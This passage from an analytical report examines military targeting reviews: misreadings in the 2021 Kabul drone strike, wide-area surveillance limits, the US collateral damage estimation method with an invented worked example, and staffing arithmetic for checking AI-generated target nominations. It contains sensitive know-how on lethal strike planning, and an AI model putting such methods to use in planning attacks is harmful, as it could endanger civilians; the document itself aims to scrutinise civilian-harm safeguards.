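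The strike team's first error was to connect the intelligence to this car, a Toyota Corolla. Corollas are extremely common, as the reporter Azmat Khan points out in Yellowstone Public Radio's *America used airstrikes to wage war with minimal risk to its troops* (2022). The driver, Zamarai Ahmadi, was collecting his boss's laptop and doing his job. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that Lieutenant General Sami Said, who investigated the strike as the Air Force's inspector general, considered the interpretation of the intelligence flawed.

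Once the team had accepted the match, ordinary events seemed to support it. A laptop bag looked like a threat. At about the time the men unloaded the jugs, a report came in that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. The team judged that the cargo loaded that afternoon was explosives, but Khan found that Ahmadi was bringing water home to his family. When a man approached the car in the courtyard, the team thought he was an accomplice. Relatives said children were running out to greet Ahmadi.

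The fireball after the strike was bigger than a Hellfire should have produced, and the team reported a secondary explosion, which seemed to confirm that the car had carried explosives. Investigators judged that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car, though they could not rule out a small amount of explosive material.

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarizes the findings of Said, who interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had taken part in the strike. He found no violation of law and concluded that the participants had believed the car was an imminent threat. He attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He recommended reducing the risk of confirmation bias, sharing more information during an operation, and reviewing how teams check for civilians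 before a strike.

The video contained evidence that could have stopped the strike. Said told reporters that a child was visible near the car two minutes before the launch, but stressed that this was "100 percent not obvious" even to a trained analyst, according to The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*. McKenzie said that the team found a few partly obscured forms moving briefly in the compound when it reviewed its footage. In CENTCOM documents described in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, one witness recalled learning only about 25 minutes after the strike that civilians had been hidden from view in the courtyard.

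McKenzie said that the strike was not rushed, because the team had followed the car for eight hours. Later in the briefing he said that his forces did not have "the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". Both statements can be true, because eight hours is a long time to follow a car but only a third of a day. A second day might have shown Ahmadi visiting the same office and carrying water home again, as an employee with a family would.

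The eight hours of surveillance focused on the car. In McKenzie's timeline, the courtyard first appears at 4:51, two minutes before the missile hit. If all six Reapers had stayed with the car throughout, the operation would have used 48 sensor-hours, and almost none of that time would have shown who lived where the car finally stopped. Khan faults the team for not reassessing the target when the car entered a residential street. A command that logs only total surveillance time would miss this problem, so it should also record how long anyone has watched the place it intends to hit.

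More time with the same video would have helped too. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* quotes Said as saying that he had weeks to review data that the strike team had to digest in hours. He also recommended adding a devil's advocate to strike teams. Having that person work through the whole watch would have required about eight analyst-hours and no extra sensor time, a small addition compared with the six Reapers. The devil's advocate might still have made no difference if the rest of the team had ignored the objections.

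Accounts differ on how far to generalize from the Kabul strike. Said advised against it repeatedly, because the team had worked quickly and under a high threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his account raises questions about the methods of the whole drone program. McKenzie expected later strikes in Afghanistan to allow time for extended observation, which would remove some of the pressure. But the misreadings and poor communication closely resemble those in Uruzgan eleven years earlier, so it is hard to attribute them just to the pressure of that week.

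### What wide-area cameras, satellites and software change

New technology may reduce some of these costs but not others. Beckett (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting*, argues that sensors with automatic recognition could find more targets than human operators, and find them faster, which would help a fleet that was too small for the campaign against Islamic State. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites CNA's finding that artificial intelligence could give planners more information about civilian patterns of life. He also notes that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the Kabul strike. Better cameras and software could well prevent some errors of this kind, though they may not make checks cheaper or quicker.

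Wide-area cameras greatly reduce the sensor time per target. An ordinary drone camera has such a narrow view that operators compare it to looking through a soda straw. RAND reported in 2012 that Gorgon Stare, a wide-area system for the Reaper, covered several square kilometres and could supply ten or more separate views. A planned successor, ARGUS, could potentially cover more than 100 square kilometres and supply 65 views. If 65 nominated houses stood within that area, one aircraft could watch them all for seven days, using about 2.6 sensor-hours per house instead of 168. But the images had a lower frame rate than ordinary video, and houses scattered across a country would still need separate aircraft.

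Someone or something then has to examine all the video. At a conference that Air & Space Forces Magazine covered, an Air Force general said that Gorgon Stare and a similar system, Blue Devil, together produced the equivalent of 12 years of video a day. Watching it all live would take more than 4,000 people at any given moment. RAND multiplied the 30 video analysts for one orbit by 3,900 expected extra views and got 117,000 people, a third of the active-duty Air Force. It called this a fictitious "scare number" because no one would staff every view that way. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Let the Machine do It*, the same general cited a RAND estimate of more than 100,000 analysts, apparently from the same calculation, as a reason to let machines take over the continuous watching.

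Giving each analyst more screens saves labor, but analysts then miss more incidents. RAND reviewed British experiments from the early 1970s in which people watched staged prison footage and pressed a button when they saw something suspicious. With one screen, they caught every incident. With four or nine screens they caught 83 to 84 percent, and with 16 screens 64 percent or fewer. An analyst who watches four houses at once cuts the labor per house by three-quarters but might miss about one incident in six. The experiments also suggested that people watch best for about an hour at a time. Detection rates could be lower for military video, because a small child who is partly hidden may be harder to notice than a prisoner running across a yard.

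Software can reduce this labor much further by flagging movement, counting people and vehicles, or comparing one day with the next. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*, Lopez reports an estimate by the director of analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that analysts may spend up to half their time on familiar activity in familiar places. Analysts welcomed automation of routine monitoring but objected to machines telling them what an activity means. The Kabul strike suggests that this distinction matters. A program that correctly logged every stop, bag and jug would have given the strike team a more complete version of the record it misread.

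None of this shortens the period that analysts need to observe. Even if software identified every person in every frame without error, analysts would still have to wait for the video to be recorded. A check that needs a week of video would still take a week, although one wide-area camera could let a command watch 65 houses at once and finish 65 checks in that time instead of one.

Frequent satellite passes add coverage in a similar way, but with gaps. Suppose a satellite photographs the house every three hours and the children are in view for 20 minutes on their walk to school. If the timing is random, the chance that a pass catches them on a given day is 20 divided by 180, or 11 percent. The chance of catching them at least once in seven school days is 56 percent, whereas a continuous camera with a clear view would record them on the first morning. If the passes come at the same hours every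 day and the walk falls between them, the satellite will never photograph the children. Satellites are better suited to detecting slow changes, such as a new wall or a growing number of parked trucks.

Reviewers don't have to wait out the minimum duration if stored footage already covers it. If a wide-area camera had already recorded the town for a month, analysts could review the flagged house's last seven days as soon as the software nominated it. Twenty-one analysts could watch all 168 hours in one eight-hour shift, and software could select the relevant parts sooner. RAND recommended in 2012 that the Air Force build a single database for its video and still images, partly to make later analysis easier.

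Reviewing stored video works only where a camera was recording in enough detail to distinguish people and someone kept the files. That is more likely in a city under constant surveillance than in a village nobody had reason to watch. The nominating system may also have used the same recordings, and they don't show what is happening now. A month of stored video of the Kabul courtyard might have shown that children lived there, but only live video could have shown them coming out to meet the car.

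## Estimating harm to civilians

A strike on a correctly identified house can still kill the people next door. Collateral damage estimation is the step-by-step procedure for predicting harm to civilians and civilian objects from a planned strike. It takes much less time than confirming a target or watching it. An analyst who already has the facts needs roughly 25 minutes, because other people have done the most laborious work, such as establishing what the target is and who lives around it.

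The 2009 and 2015 editions of the American method are public. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a newer edition, 3160.01E, dated July 31, 2024, so rules from the older editions may have changed. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands, and a NATO center in Britain, teach the same course, so the method matters beyond US forces.

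### Five questions before a strike

In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reduced the method to five questions that someone must answer before attacking any target:

1. Can I positively identify the object?
2. Are there civilians, protected places, involuntary human shields or serious environmental hazards within reach of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
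4. If not, how many civilians would the attack injure or kill?
5. Would that be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

Level 1 of the method deals with the first two questions, Levels 2 to 4 with the third, and Level 5 with the fourth. A commander judges whether the harm would be excessive, which no level calculates. The casualty estimate helps determine how senior that commander must be.

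### The radius and the hazard area

Most of the analyst's work consists of drawing a line around the target and looking for civilians inside it. The distance from the target to the line is the collateral effects radius. It combines how far the warhead's most dangerous effect reaches with how far the weapon may land from the target's true position. The second part has its own formula:

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

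Each error is the radius of a circle that contains 90 percent of cases. If a bomb usually lands within three metres of its aimpoint and the target's coordinates are accurate to four metres, the total error is five metres.

The collateral hazard area is the zone within a radius that analysts measure from the edge of the target or from the aimpoint, the exact spot the weapon should hit. By definition, civilians and civilian objects inside this area face an unacceptable risk.

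In 2009, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined acceptable risk at Levels 1 to 3 as a less than 10 percent chance that a person standing in the open in summer clothing would suffer a serious or lethal wound. At Level 4, they defined it as less than 1 percent structural damage to nearby buildings from the blast.

A target can therefore pass even though people outside the line are in some danger. Suppose 20 people stand just beyond the line and each has a 10 percent chance of being seriously wounded. If the chances are independent, there is an 88 percent probability that at least one of them is seriously wounded. This is close to a worst case, because the risk falls with distance and the published radii are conservative. The radii in the 2009 tables are rounded up and, for guided weapons at Levels 3 and 4, are based on the least accurate guidance system available for each warhead.

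### The five levels

Each level ends in a result of "low" or "high". A low result ends the estimate, and forces may attack under that level's restrictions. A high result sends the target to the next level, where the hazard area is usually smaller because the analyst assumes a more specific weapon, a particular fuze or both. The tighter restrictions protect civilians, but a pilot who may use only one type of bomb has fewer options if something goes wrong.

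At Level 1, the analyst needs the identification, the rules of engagement, imagery, the no-strike list and a single radius that covers almost every conventional weapon in the US inventory. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divided the work into eight steps in 2015. The analyst:

- confirms that someone has identified the target
- outlines it
- checks that the rules of engagement allow an attack
- asks whether the target also serves civilians
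- draws the hazard area
- lists the civilian and protected places inside it
- looks for anything that could release a toxic cloud
- looks for other dangers to health or the environment, such as flooding

Even a small building counts unless it is clearly uninhabitable, like an animal pen or a roofless building. The result is low only if the analyst finds none of these problems, and commanders may then use nearly any conventional weapon. Any civilian place inside the area makes the result high, so high results must be normal in towns.

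Both editions call Level 1 the most important and complex step, and the later levels reuse what the analyst learns there. Some findings also lead directly to a casualty estimate at Level 5, such as that the target is dual-use (serving both military and civilian purposes) or that a strike on it could release toxic material. For a possible toxic release, the analyst sends the planned attack to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which models the cloud. The National Center for Medical Intelligence handles other environmental hazards. These requests add elapsed time that the analyst cannot control.

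At Level 2, the analyst checks whether any guided weapon would be safe enough, using one radius for guided weapons with a single warhead and another for guided cluster weapons. The quickest approach is to draw the radius around the whole target and, if that area contains civilian places, try again around each aimpoint. If the area is clear, the result is low and forces may use any guided weapon of that type, with a few exceptions. Otherwise, the target moves to Level 3. Unguided weapons cannot get a low result at Level 2. The 2009 edition had a separate test for them that compared the size of the target with the weapon's accuracy, but the Joint Chiefs removed that test in 2015.

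At Level 3, the analyst considers a particular warhead and fuze, measures the distance from each aimpoint to the nearest civilian place, and compares it with the radius in a table. For many guided bombs the table has two values, one for explosions in the air or at the surface, where the main danger is fragments, and one for delayed fuzes that let the bomb explode underground, where the soil absorbs the fragments and the main danger is debris thrown out of the crater. If the radius is no larger than the distance, the result is low. Otherwise it is high and the target moves to Level 4, except that under the 2009 rules it goes straight to Level 5 when a guided bomb has to explode at the surface to work. Under the 2015 rules, any outdoor civilian place in the area makes Level 5 compulsory.

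Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors. Guided bombs normally have to explode underground or inside the target, so the main remaining danger is that the blast brings down a neighboring building. The analyst needs to know how nearby buildings are built, because a mud-brick house collapses more easily than a concrete one. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff described this analysis as time consuming and "intelligence intensive", and provided average values for structures that the analyst cannot classify. Planners can also move the aimpoint or change the direction of attack, since bombs tend to land long and throw most of their fragments forward. The 2009 edition required a stated direction of attack at this level, but this became optional for guided weapons in 2015.

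If Level 4 is also high, the analyst estimates casualties at Level 5, using the floor area of the affected buildings and tables of how many people normally occupy such buildings by day and by night. The result is "Level 5 high" if the estimate exceeds the civilian casualty cutoff set by the rules of engagement, and "Level 5 low" otherwise. In both editions, a high result requires approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated that authority.

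"Low" at Level 1 means the analyst found no civilian places in the hazard area, but at Level 5 the analyst may expect several civilians to be injured or killed, as long as the number doesn't exceed the cutoff. If a briefing reports only "low" without the level, its readers can't tell which meaning applies.

A target with several aimpoints needs an assessment for each, and the most restrictive result applies to the whole target. A compound with five aimpoints can take much more work than a single house.

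### A worked example

The real radii are on a classified network, so all the radii, distances, population densities and cutoffs below are invented. In this example, the software has flagged the house at the edge of town, and planners place one aimpoint at its center. A two-story house stands 12 meters away, a single-story house 25 meters away, and an open square with a weekly market about 50 meters away.

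| Level | Invented radius | Civilian places inside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: nearly any conventional weapon | 900 m | Much of the town | High |
| 2: any guided single-warhead weapon | 400 m | Several streets | High |
| 3: one small guided bomb, delayed fuze | 60 m | Both houses, half the square | High |
| 4: same bomb, brick houses | 30 m | One house and half of the other | High |

For Level 5, the analyst goes through the affected places one at a time, using the formula from the 2009 edition:

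casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is the share of people present whom the method counts as casualties, either 1.0 or 0.25. It is 1.0 for outdoor places and for any building that reaches into the inner half of the radius, here 15 metres. It is 0.25 for a building that only the outer half touches. The analyst uses the Level 4 radius for buildings and the larger Level 3 radius for outdoor places, because people outside have no walls to protect them.

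The two-storey house has 2,400 square feet of floor space, 1,200 on each floor, all inside the radius. The single-storey house has 1,500 square feet and the square has 4,000, with half of each inside. The assumed density for housing is two people per 1,000 square feet by day and five at night. For the square, it is one person per 1,000 square feet on an ordinary day, none at night and ten on market mornings.

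| Place | Affected area (sq ft) | Casualty factor | Day | Night | Market morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-storey house | 2,400 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 12.0 | 4.8 |
| Single-storey house | 750 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Square | 2,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| Total, rounded up | | | 8 | 13 | 26 |

With a cutoff of ten, only the daytime estimate of eight civilians injured or killed passes. Under the 2015 rules, the analyst would record the target as Level 5 low, with a restriction to attack by day and not during the market.

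Small changes to the inputs can change this answer. If the two-storey house stood 16 metres away instead of 12, it would fall outside the inner half of the radius and its casualty factor would drop from 1.0 to 0.25. The night estimate would fall from 13 to four, and a night attack would pass. Real danger doesn't drop by three-quarters in four metres, so the measurements are worth rechecking when an estimate is close to the cutoff.

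The estimate also depends on how the flagged house is classified. The table has no row for the people inside it, because the worksheet includes the target itself only when it is dual-use. That makes sense if the house only stores weapons. But if a family also lives there and the house has 1,500 square feet, classifying it as dual-use would add three people by day and 7.5 at night, raising the totals to 11 by day, 21 at night and 29 on a market morning. All three exceed the cutoff, so the strike would become Level 5 high and might need the Secretary of Defense's approval.

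In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff left it to commanders to decide from current intelligence whether a protected building is dual-use. The analyst can add the people inside to the casualty estimate if intelligence shows that they are human shields, but someone has to know they are there. If a reviewer wrongly accepts the software's label of "weapons store", the residents may be missing from both the identification and the casualty estimate.

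### How long one estimate takes

Neither edition gives a time per estimate, but the Joint Targeting School publishes its class schedule. Students complete 28 practical exercises in 11.5 hours: four in 1.5 hours, ten in four hours, and two sets of seven in three hours each.

11.5 hours × 60 ÷ 28 exercises ≈ 25 minutes per exercise

The first four exercises cover only Levels 1 to 4 and average 22.5 minutes. The last 14 average nearly 26 minutes, even though the students have had more practice by then, perhaps because the problems are harder.

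These times are for beginners, and an experienced analyst may well be faster. But the exercises omit much of the work that an operational estimate requires. The school provides software with supporting imagery, and presumably the facts about each target, so students would not have to establish what the target is, find a recent image, resolve a conflict in the no-strike list or wait for another agency to model a toxic cloud. They also don't have to explain to a commander where the numbers came from.

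Checking the neighboring buildings could take longer than the calculation. If an analyst spends five minutes finding out the function and construction of each of 20 buildings, that adds 100 minutes and brings the total to about two hours. Five minutes is a guess, and a command that already has good records of the area would need less. It seems reasonable to allow 25 minutes for the calculation and up to two hours for the full estimate in a built-up area.

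When time is short, people at the scene can make a quicker estimate. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff described this as a field estimate, typically given by voice during dynamic targeting by an aircrew, a forward observer or a soldier directing aircraft. They called it a "degraded mode" of estimation that may increase the risk, and said it typically may not include Level 4. They also told commanders to make sure the approval chain included a certified analyst.

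Training more analysts takes about a week each, plus local certification. The Joint Targeting School's course lasts 40 hours:

| Part of the course | Hours |
|---|---|
| Preparation before the course | 2.0 |
| Lectures | 18.5 |
| Practical exercises, including half an hour of course feedback | 12.0 |
| Reading outside class | 4.0 |
| Quizzes and examinations | 3.5 |

The school has 30 seats per course and aims for no more than 15 students per instructor. Students must score at least 80 percent on both a practical and a written examination, and anyone who fails either has to repeat the whole course. Under the 2015 rules, graduates also had to certify with the office where they would work, partly by making accurate estimates under supervision. They had to recertify after 12 months without practice. A command that suddenly receives many more nominations therefore can't assign untrained officers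 to estimate the harm.

### What the method leaves out

The method does not count people whose presence nobody can predict, such as a driver on the road or someone walking past. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged this in 2009 and made commanders responsible for looking out for groups of civilians. Analysts must include crowds they can foresee, such as rush-hour traffic or a soccer match. In the worked example, the market appears in the estimate only because someone knew which day it was held, and a one-day watch could easily have missed it.

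The method also assumes that weapons work as designed. A bomb with a failed guidance system may land far outside the hazard area, and the estimate doesn't include that possibility.

For the flagged house, a more serious omission is secondary explosions, for example from a weapons cache. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the method does not account for them because no one can consistently predict them. If the software is right and the crates contain explosives, the blast could reach well beyond the radius for the bomb alone, so the estimate would be least reliable when the identification is correct. Commanders are supposed to keep this risk in mind.

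The radii are based on rolling terrain and soft soil. According to the 2015 edition, the effects can reach significantly farther on flat, open ground. Some weapons need no formal estimate, including tank guns and many of the cannons and rockets that aircraft fire directly at a target.

Estimates also go out of date. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs called them "perishable", and a family that arrives after the analyst has finished will not be counted. The 2015 edition is stricter about estimates that replace the standard population figures with direct knowledge of who is present, which are valid only while forces maintain both the identification and the pattern-of-life data. If a commander relies on a drone crew's report that the house next door is empty, drone surveillance has to continue until the strike. A one-day delay would add 24 sensor-hours, although the calculation itself took only minutes.

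An unfinished estimate does not necessarily stop an attack. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the estimation method should not be the sole reason to delay fire on a time-sensitive target. In 2015 they extended this to any legal military target. The law of war still requires precautions, but an analyst can't rely on the method alone to get more time.

### How old the imagery may be

The 90-day limit on imagery, and its extension to 180 days where nothing suggests a change, come from the 2009 edition by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The condition for the extension is less strict than it sounds, since there may be no indications of change only because nobody has looked at the area for five months.

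Under the 2015 edition, an analyst who cannot base the estimate on imagery less than 90 days old must present the additional risk to the commander. The instructions for Level 1 no longer include the 180-day allowance. The rule is therefore stricter for a 120-day-old image, because the analyst must now warn the commander even if nothing seems to have changed. But it may be looser for a 200-day-old image, because the step sets no upper limit and an analyst could apparently use the image after giving the warning.

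Even a 90-day-old image can be out of date in a war. A street that was empty in June may be full of displaced families in August, and the June image would still satisfy both editions. A reviewer should therefore ask when the image was taken, as well as whether it meets the rule, and whether there has been fighting or an evacuation nearby since then.

### What automated tools speed up

Analysts can do the whole calculation by hand, but they have used software for years. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff authorized two programs, the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System and the Fast Assessment Strike Tool-Collateral Damage. The Joint Targeting School now lists another, Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation, among its course materials. The school also gives a one-hour introduction to automation after the final examinations, but students do not have to pass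 it. They qualify by showing that they understand the method.

Software can look up the radius for each weapon, draw the hazard area on an image, measure distances, find the right row of a population table and multiply the figures. It can also compare ten weapons in the time an analyst would need to check one, which might lead planners to a less harmful option they would not otherwise have considered.

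The school's examination rules give a small indication of the time saved. Students have 105 minutes for the practical examination if they use a calculator and 90 minutes, about one-seventh less, if they use an electronic format or worksheet. A full program that also draws and measures would presumably save more.

Automating the calculation can save only limited time, however, because confirming a building takes much longer. Confirmation takes an estimated three to eight analyst-hours when the records are good, so eliminating the 25-minute calculation would cut the combined time by only 5 to 12 percent. Compared with a week of observation, the saving would hardly be noticeable.

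Faster software also doesn't correct errors in the information it receives. For example, a database might list the building next to the flagged house as a shop when it is a clinic with overnight patients. The program would use the population figures for a shop and estimate that almost nobody is there at night. It might then recommend attacking only at night, when the patients are in bed and most of the staff have gone home. That recommendation would put more patients at risk even though every calculation was correct.

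The population tables have a similar weakness because they describe what is normal for a type of building in a region. Combatant commands were responsible for them in 2009, and by 2015 commands were setting priorities for new tables with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center. Even good tables can't show that two families are now sharing one house, which the analyst would learn only from someone who had watched or visited the street. In the worked example, doubling the number of people in the two-storey house would raise the daytime estimate from eight to 12, which is above the cutoff.

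Official approval of a tool doesn't settle these problems, because an accredited program can still use an outdated list of schools. The group that produces the radius tables also accredits software that estimates how much one building shields another. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff explained that ordinary line-of-sight programs may not accurately reproduce the effects of weapons and fuzes, which is a good reason to test the physics.

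The estimate is only partly independent of a machine nomination. Weapon radii come from tests and models that don't involve the nominating software, and the population tables usually come from a separate source too. But the target's identification may come straight from the nomination, and the nominating and estimating programs may take their map of surrounding buildings from the same database. A reviewer can check this in a few minutes by asking where each input came from, which is probably more useful than repeating the calculation.

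### How accurate the estimates are

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 2009 that the method does not predict the actual outcome of an attack. They listed the operational environment, weapon reliability and intelligence quality as the main reasons an outcome may differ from the estimate. Analysts must never present a Level 5 figure as an expected casualty count. The radii come from computer models, weapons tests and combat observations, all of which contain some error.

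Some assumptions make the estimates too high. The radii are deliberately generous, and the method counts everyone in the affected part of a building near the explosion as a casualty, although some would probably escape serious injury. Other assumptions make the estimates too low, because the method leaves out passers-by and secondary explosions. Debris thrown by the blast adds uncertainty. Both editions call it a significant hazard that forces have observed in operations, but whose effects nobody had characterized. It is hard to tell from the method alone whether these errors cancel out.

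According to the Joint Chiefs, the technical updates in the 2015 edition drew on lessons from operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya and against Islamic State. In their summary of the changes, the Joint Chiefs do not say how far earlier estimates had been from the actual results.

More accurate radii would not prevent misidentification, which the Joint Chiefs blame for most collateral damage incidents. They also would not have helped in Mosul in 2017, where the attackers did not know that civilians were in the building they hit. Nearly everyone killed was in that building, so even a perfect estimate of the danger to neighboring houses would not have counted them.

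A fair test of accuracy would compare the estimate for each strike with a count made on the ground afterward. Aerial video is a poor substitute because it may never show people who died under a collapsed roof. The test would have to include strikes that nobody complained about, because investigations of reported deaths mostly find cases where the estimate was too low. It would also need many strikes, because a single outcome can't show whether an estimate was sound. If an analyst estimates eight casualties and nobody is hurt, the estimate may have been wrong, or the residents may have been out that morning. A command that wants to know how accurate its estimates are should keep each worksheet, with its imagery date and population figures, so that investigators can later tell whether an error came from the weapon, the data or the identification.

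## How many nominations arrive and how many people full checks would need

A command has enough people to watch one house for a day, but whether it has enough to do this for every nomination depends on how many arrive. Published nomination rates are hard to compare because they measure different things.

### What the reported rates count

The best-known figures come from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of Israel's military. In Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, he recalled that Israel used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year. During the 2021 war with Hamas, a new directorate of several hundred people using AI software generated 100 a day, and forces attacked half of them.

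That is a 730-fold increase. However, JNS's *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month'* reports that in 2022 Kochavi claimed only that the software produced a year's worth of targets in a month, a twelvefold increase. Both claims could be true if 100 a day was a wartime burst, or if the monthly figure covered every front and not just Gaza. The wartime figure is at least plausible. According to The Washington Post, an Israeli intelligence commander said that data science helped the military hit 450 targets in that 11-day war. Nine days at 100 a day would produce 900 targets, so forces would have hit 450 if they attacked half.

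The figures for the next Gaza war are less consistent. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* reports that the directorate started the war with several thousand targets, tripled its list, produced about 150 a day and struck more than 12,000. Israel announced the 12,000 on November 2, 2023, day 27 of the war. At 150 a day, the directorate would have added about 4,000 targets by then. Tripling a list from 4,000 to 12,000, for example, would have required 8,000 new targets, or nearly 300 a day. Perhaps other units added targets of their own, or the total includes repeat strikes. A planner using these figures could misjudge the review workload by a factor of two.

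American figures for the 2026 war with Iran mostly count strikes. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the transcript in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. The total after 48 hours was just over 1,250, according to Naval Today's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), which suggests about 250 on the second day. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, estimated 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Caine put the total for the whole 38 days at more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. He said that 4,000 of them were dynamic targets that appeared once aircraft were in the air, according to an article on Joint Base San Antonio's website.

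The highest rates are goals. In *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter* (Wright, 2026), the general who leads the US Army's long-range fires headquarters in Europe sets a minimum of 1,500 targets a day to develop, track and pass on. One European general wants to identify 3,000 a day. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps, the American unit that developed Maven for targeting, hopes to make 1,000 decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

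| Case | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza, before the software | 50 a year | Targets that analysts produced |
| Gaza, 2021 | 100 a day | Targets generated, about half of them attacked |
| Gaza, 2023 | 150 a day | Targets produced and sent to forces |
| Iran, first day | Over 1,000 | Targets struck |
| Iran, 38-day average | About 340 a day | Targets struck, about 105 of them dynamic |
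| US Army in Europe | 1,500 a day | Planning goal: targets to develop, track and pass on |
| European general | 3,000 a day | Wish: targets to identify |
| XVIII Airborne Corps | 1,000 an hour | Hope: decisions to choose or dismiss a target |

None of these rates clearly counts the proposals software makes before any human has approved them, which is the figure a reviewer most needs. Strike counts leave out the nominations that reviewers reject, even though those also take time to check. Strike counts also include targets that people found without software.

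Target nominations were already numerous before machines began making them. Staffs nominated some 30,000 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to a US air command report cited in *Time Sensitive/Dynamic Targeting Analysis Techniques and Results* (Newman, Sokoly and colleagues, 2005). If nearly all of those came in the three weeks of major combat, the average was about 1,400 a day.

### Did 20 people do the work of 2,000?

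Supporters of Maven often compare its use with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco writes that the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 time-critical targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had about 20 people in its cell, whereas the earlier one "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Two years later, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco made the stronger claim that 20 people had accomplished work that "had required" 2,000.

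Smith's *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting* describes a dynamic targeting cell of 25 people that developed more than 3,000 targets and assigned more than 2,000 of them for attack in three weeks. If this is the 2003 cell, as seems likely, software reduced it from 25 people to 20. Most of the 2,000 people would then have worked outside the cell, in places such as the rest of the air operations center and the units that supplied its intelligence. A fair comparison would also count the people outside the corps's cell who run its satellites, process its data and maintain its software. At least 21 companies helped develop the system.

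The tasks also differ, since the 2003 cell directed aircraft, while the corps mainly coordinates artillery and missiles. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the planning cycle for air strikes significantly more complex. The corps also achieved its result in exercises, which start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. An exercise can measure how quickly a staff moves a target from detection to firing, but it is a poor test of whether anyone would notice that a family had moved into a targeted building, unless the organizers plant such a mistake and record who catches it.

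The time available per target also suggests that the 2003 cell prioritized throughput. It developed about 143 targets a day. If all 25 people worked 12 hours, they spent about 2.1 person-hours on each target. A 20-person cell matching that output would have 1.7. That might be enough for a quick desk check of good records, but it is far too little for a day's observation, so people outside the cell had to do any such observation.

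In Wikipedia's *Project Maven*, a senior targeting officer estimates that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds with the software and one every two minutes without. Even in two minutes he could hardly open the source data, so he was probably approving work that others had already done. If 20 people made the hoped-for 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

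The comparison therefore shows a lot about throughput but almost nothing about how thoroughly nominations were checked, and it doesn't show that checking got worse. Maven spares soldiers a lot of manual searching and retyping, and a command could use the time saved to open the video behind each nomination or to process more nominations.

### The staffing arithmetic

To find how many analysts a command needs on duty each day, multiply the number of nominations by the hours each one takes, and divide by the hours of useful work each analyst does:

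analysts = nominations per day × hours per nomination ÷ productive hours per analyst

Sensors need a different formula because a camera stays on one target for the whole watch:

feeds needed at once = nominations per day × length of watch in days

The second formula applies Little's law, a general result about queues. Under this law, the average number of things in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. If 50 houses a day come under observation and each stays there for two days, cameras must cover an average of 100 houses at a time. The law holds even when nominations arrive unevenly, as long as the system keeps up with them over time.

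Suppose each nomination requires:

- 2 analyst-hours to confirm the target's identity
- 0.4 analyst-hours for the damage estimate, based on the 25 minutes that students take in training
- 48 analyst-hours for a 24-hour watch with two analysts at the screen throughout

Fully checking one nomination takes a total of 50.4 analyst-hours. If each analyst works eight productive hours a day, checking 50 nominations a day requires 315 analysts (50 × 50.4 ÷ 8) and 50 continuous feeds. At 1,000 nominations a day, the command needs 6,300 analysts and 1,000 feeds.

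These assumptions mostly understate the staff needed. Two hours is less than the three to eight estimated earlier for a building with good records, and few people do eight hours of useful work in a shift. The 315 analysts are only those on duty on a given day. If each works five days a week, the command has to employ 441. For 1,000 nominations a day, it would have to employ 8,820. The feeds would be even harder to supply. At RAND's maximum of 192 people per drone orbit, 1,000 orbits would take 192,000 people.

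Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Assumption changed | Hours each | Analysts at 50 a day | Analysts at 1,000 a day | Feeds at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 315 | 6,300 | 1,000 |
| Identity takes eight hours | 56.4 | 353 | 7,050 | 1,000 |
| Six productive hours per analyst | 50.4 | 420 | 8,400 | 1,000 |
| One analyst at the screen | 26.4 | 165 | 3,300 | 1,000 |
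| Seven-day watch | 338.4 | 2,115 | 42,300 | 7,000 |
| Watch only one nomination in ten | 7.2 | 45 | 900 | 100 |
| No watch | 2.4 | 15 | 300 | 0 |

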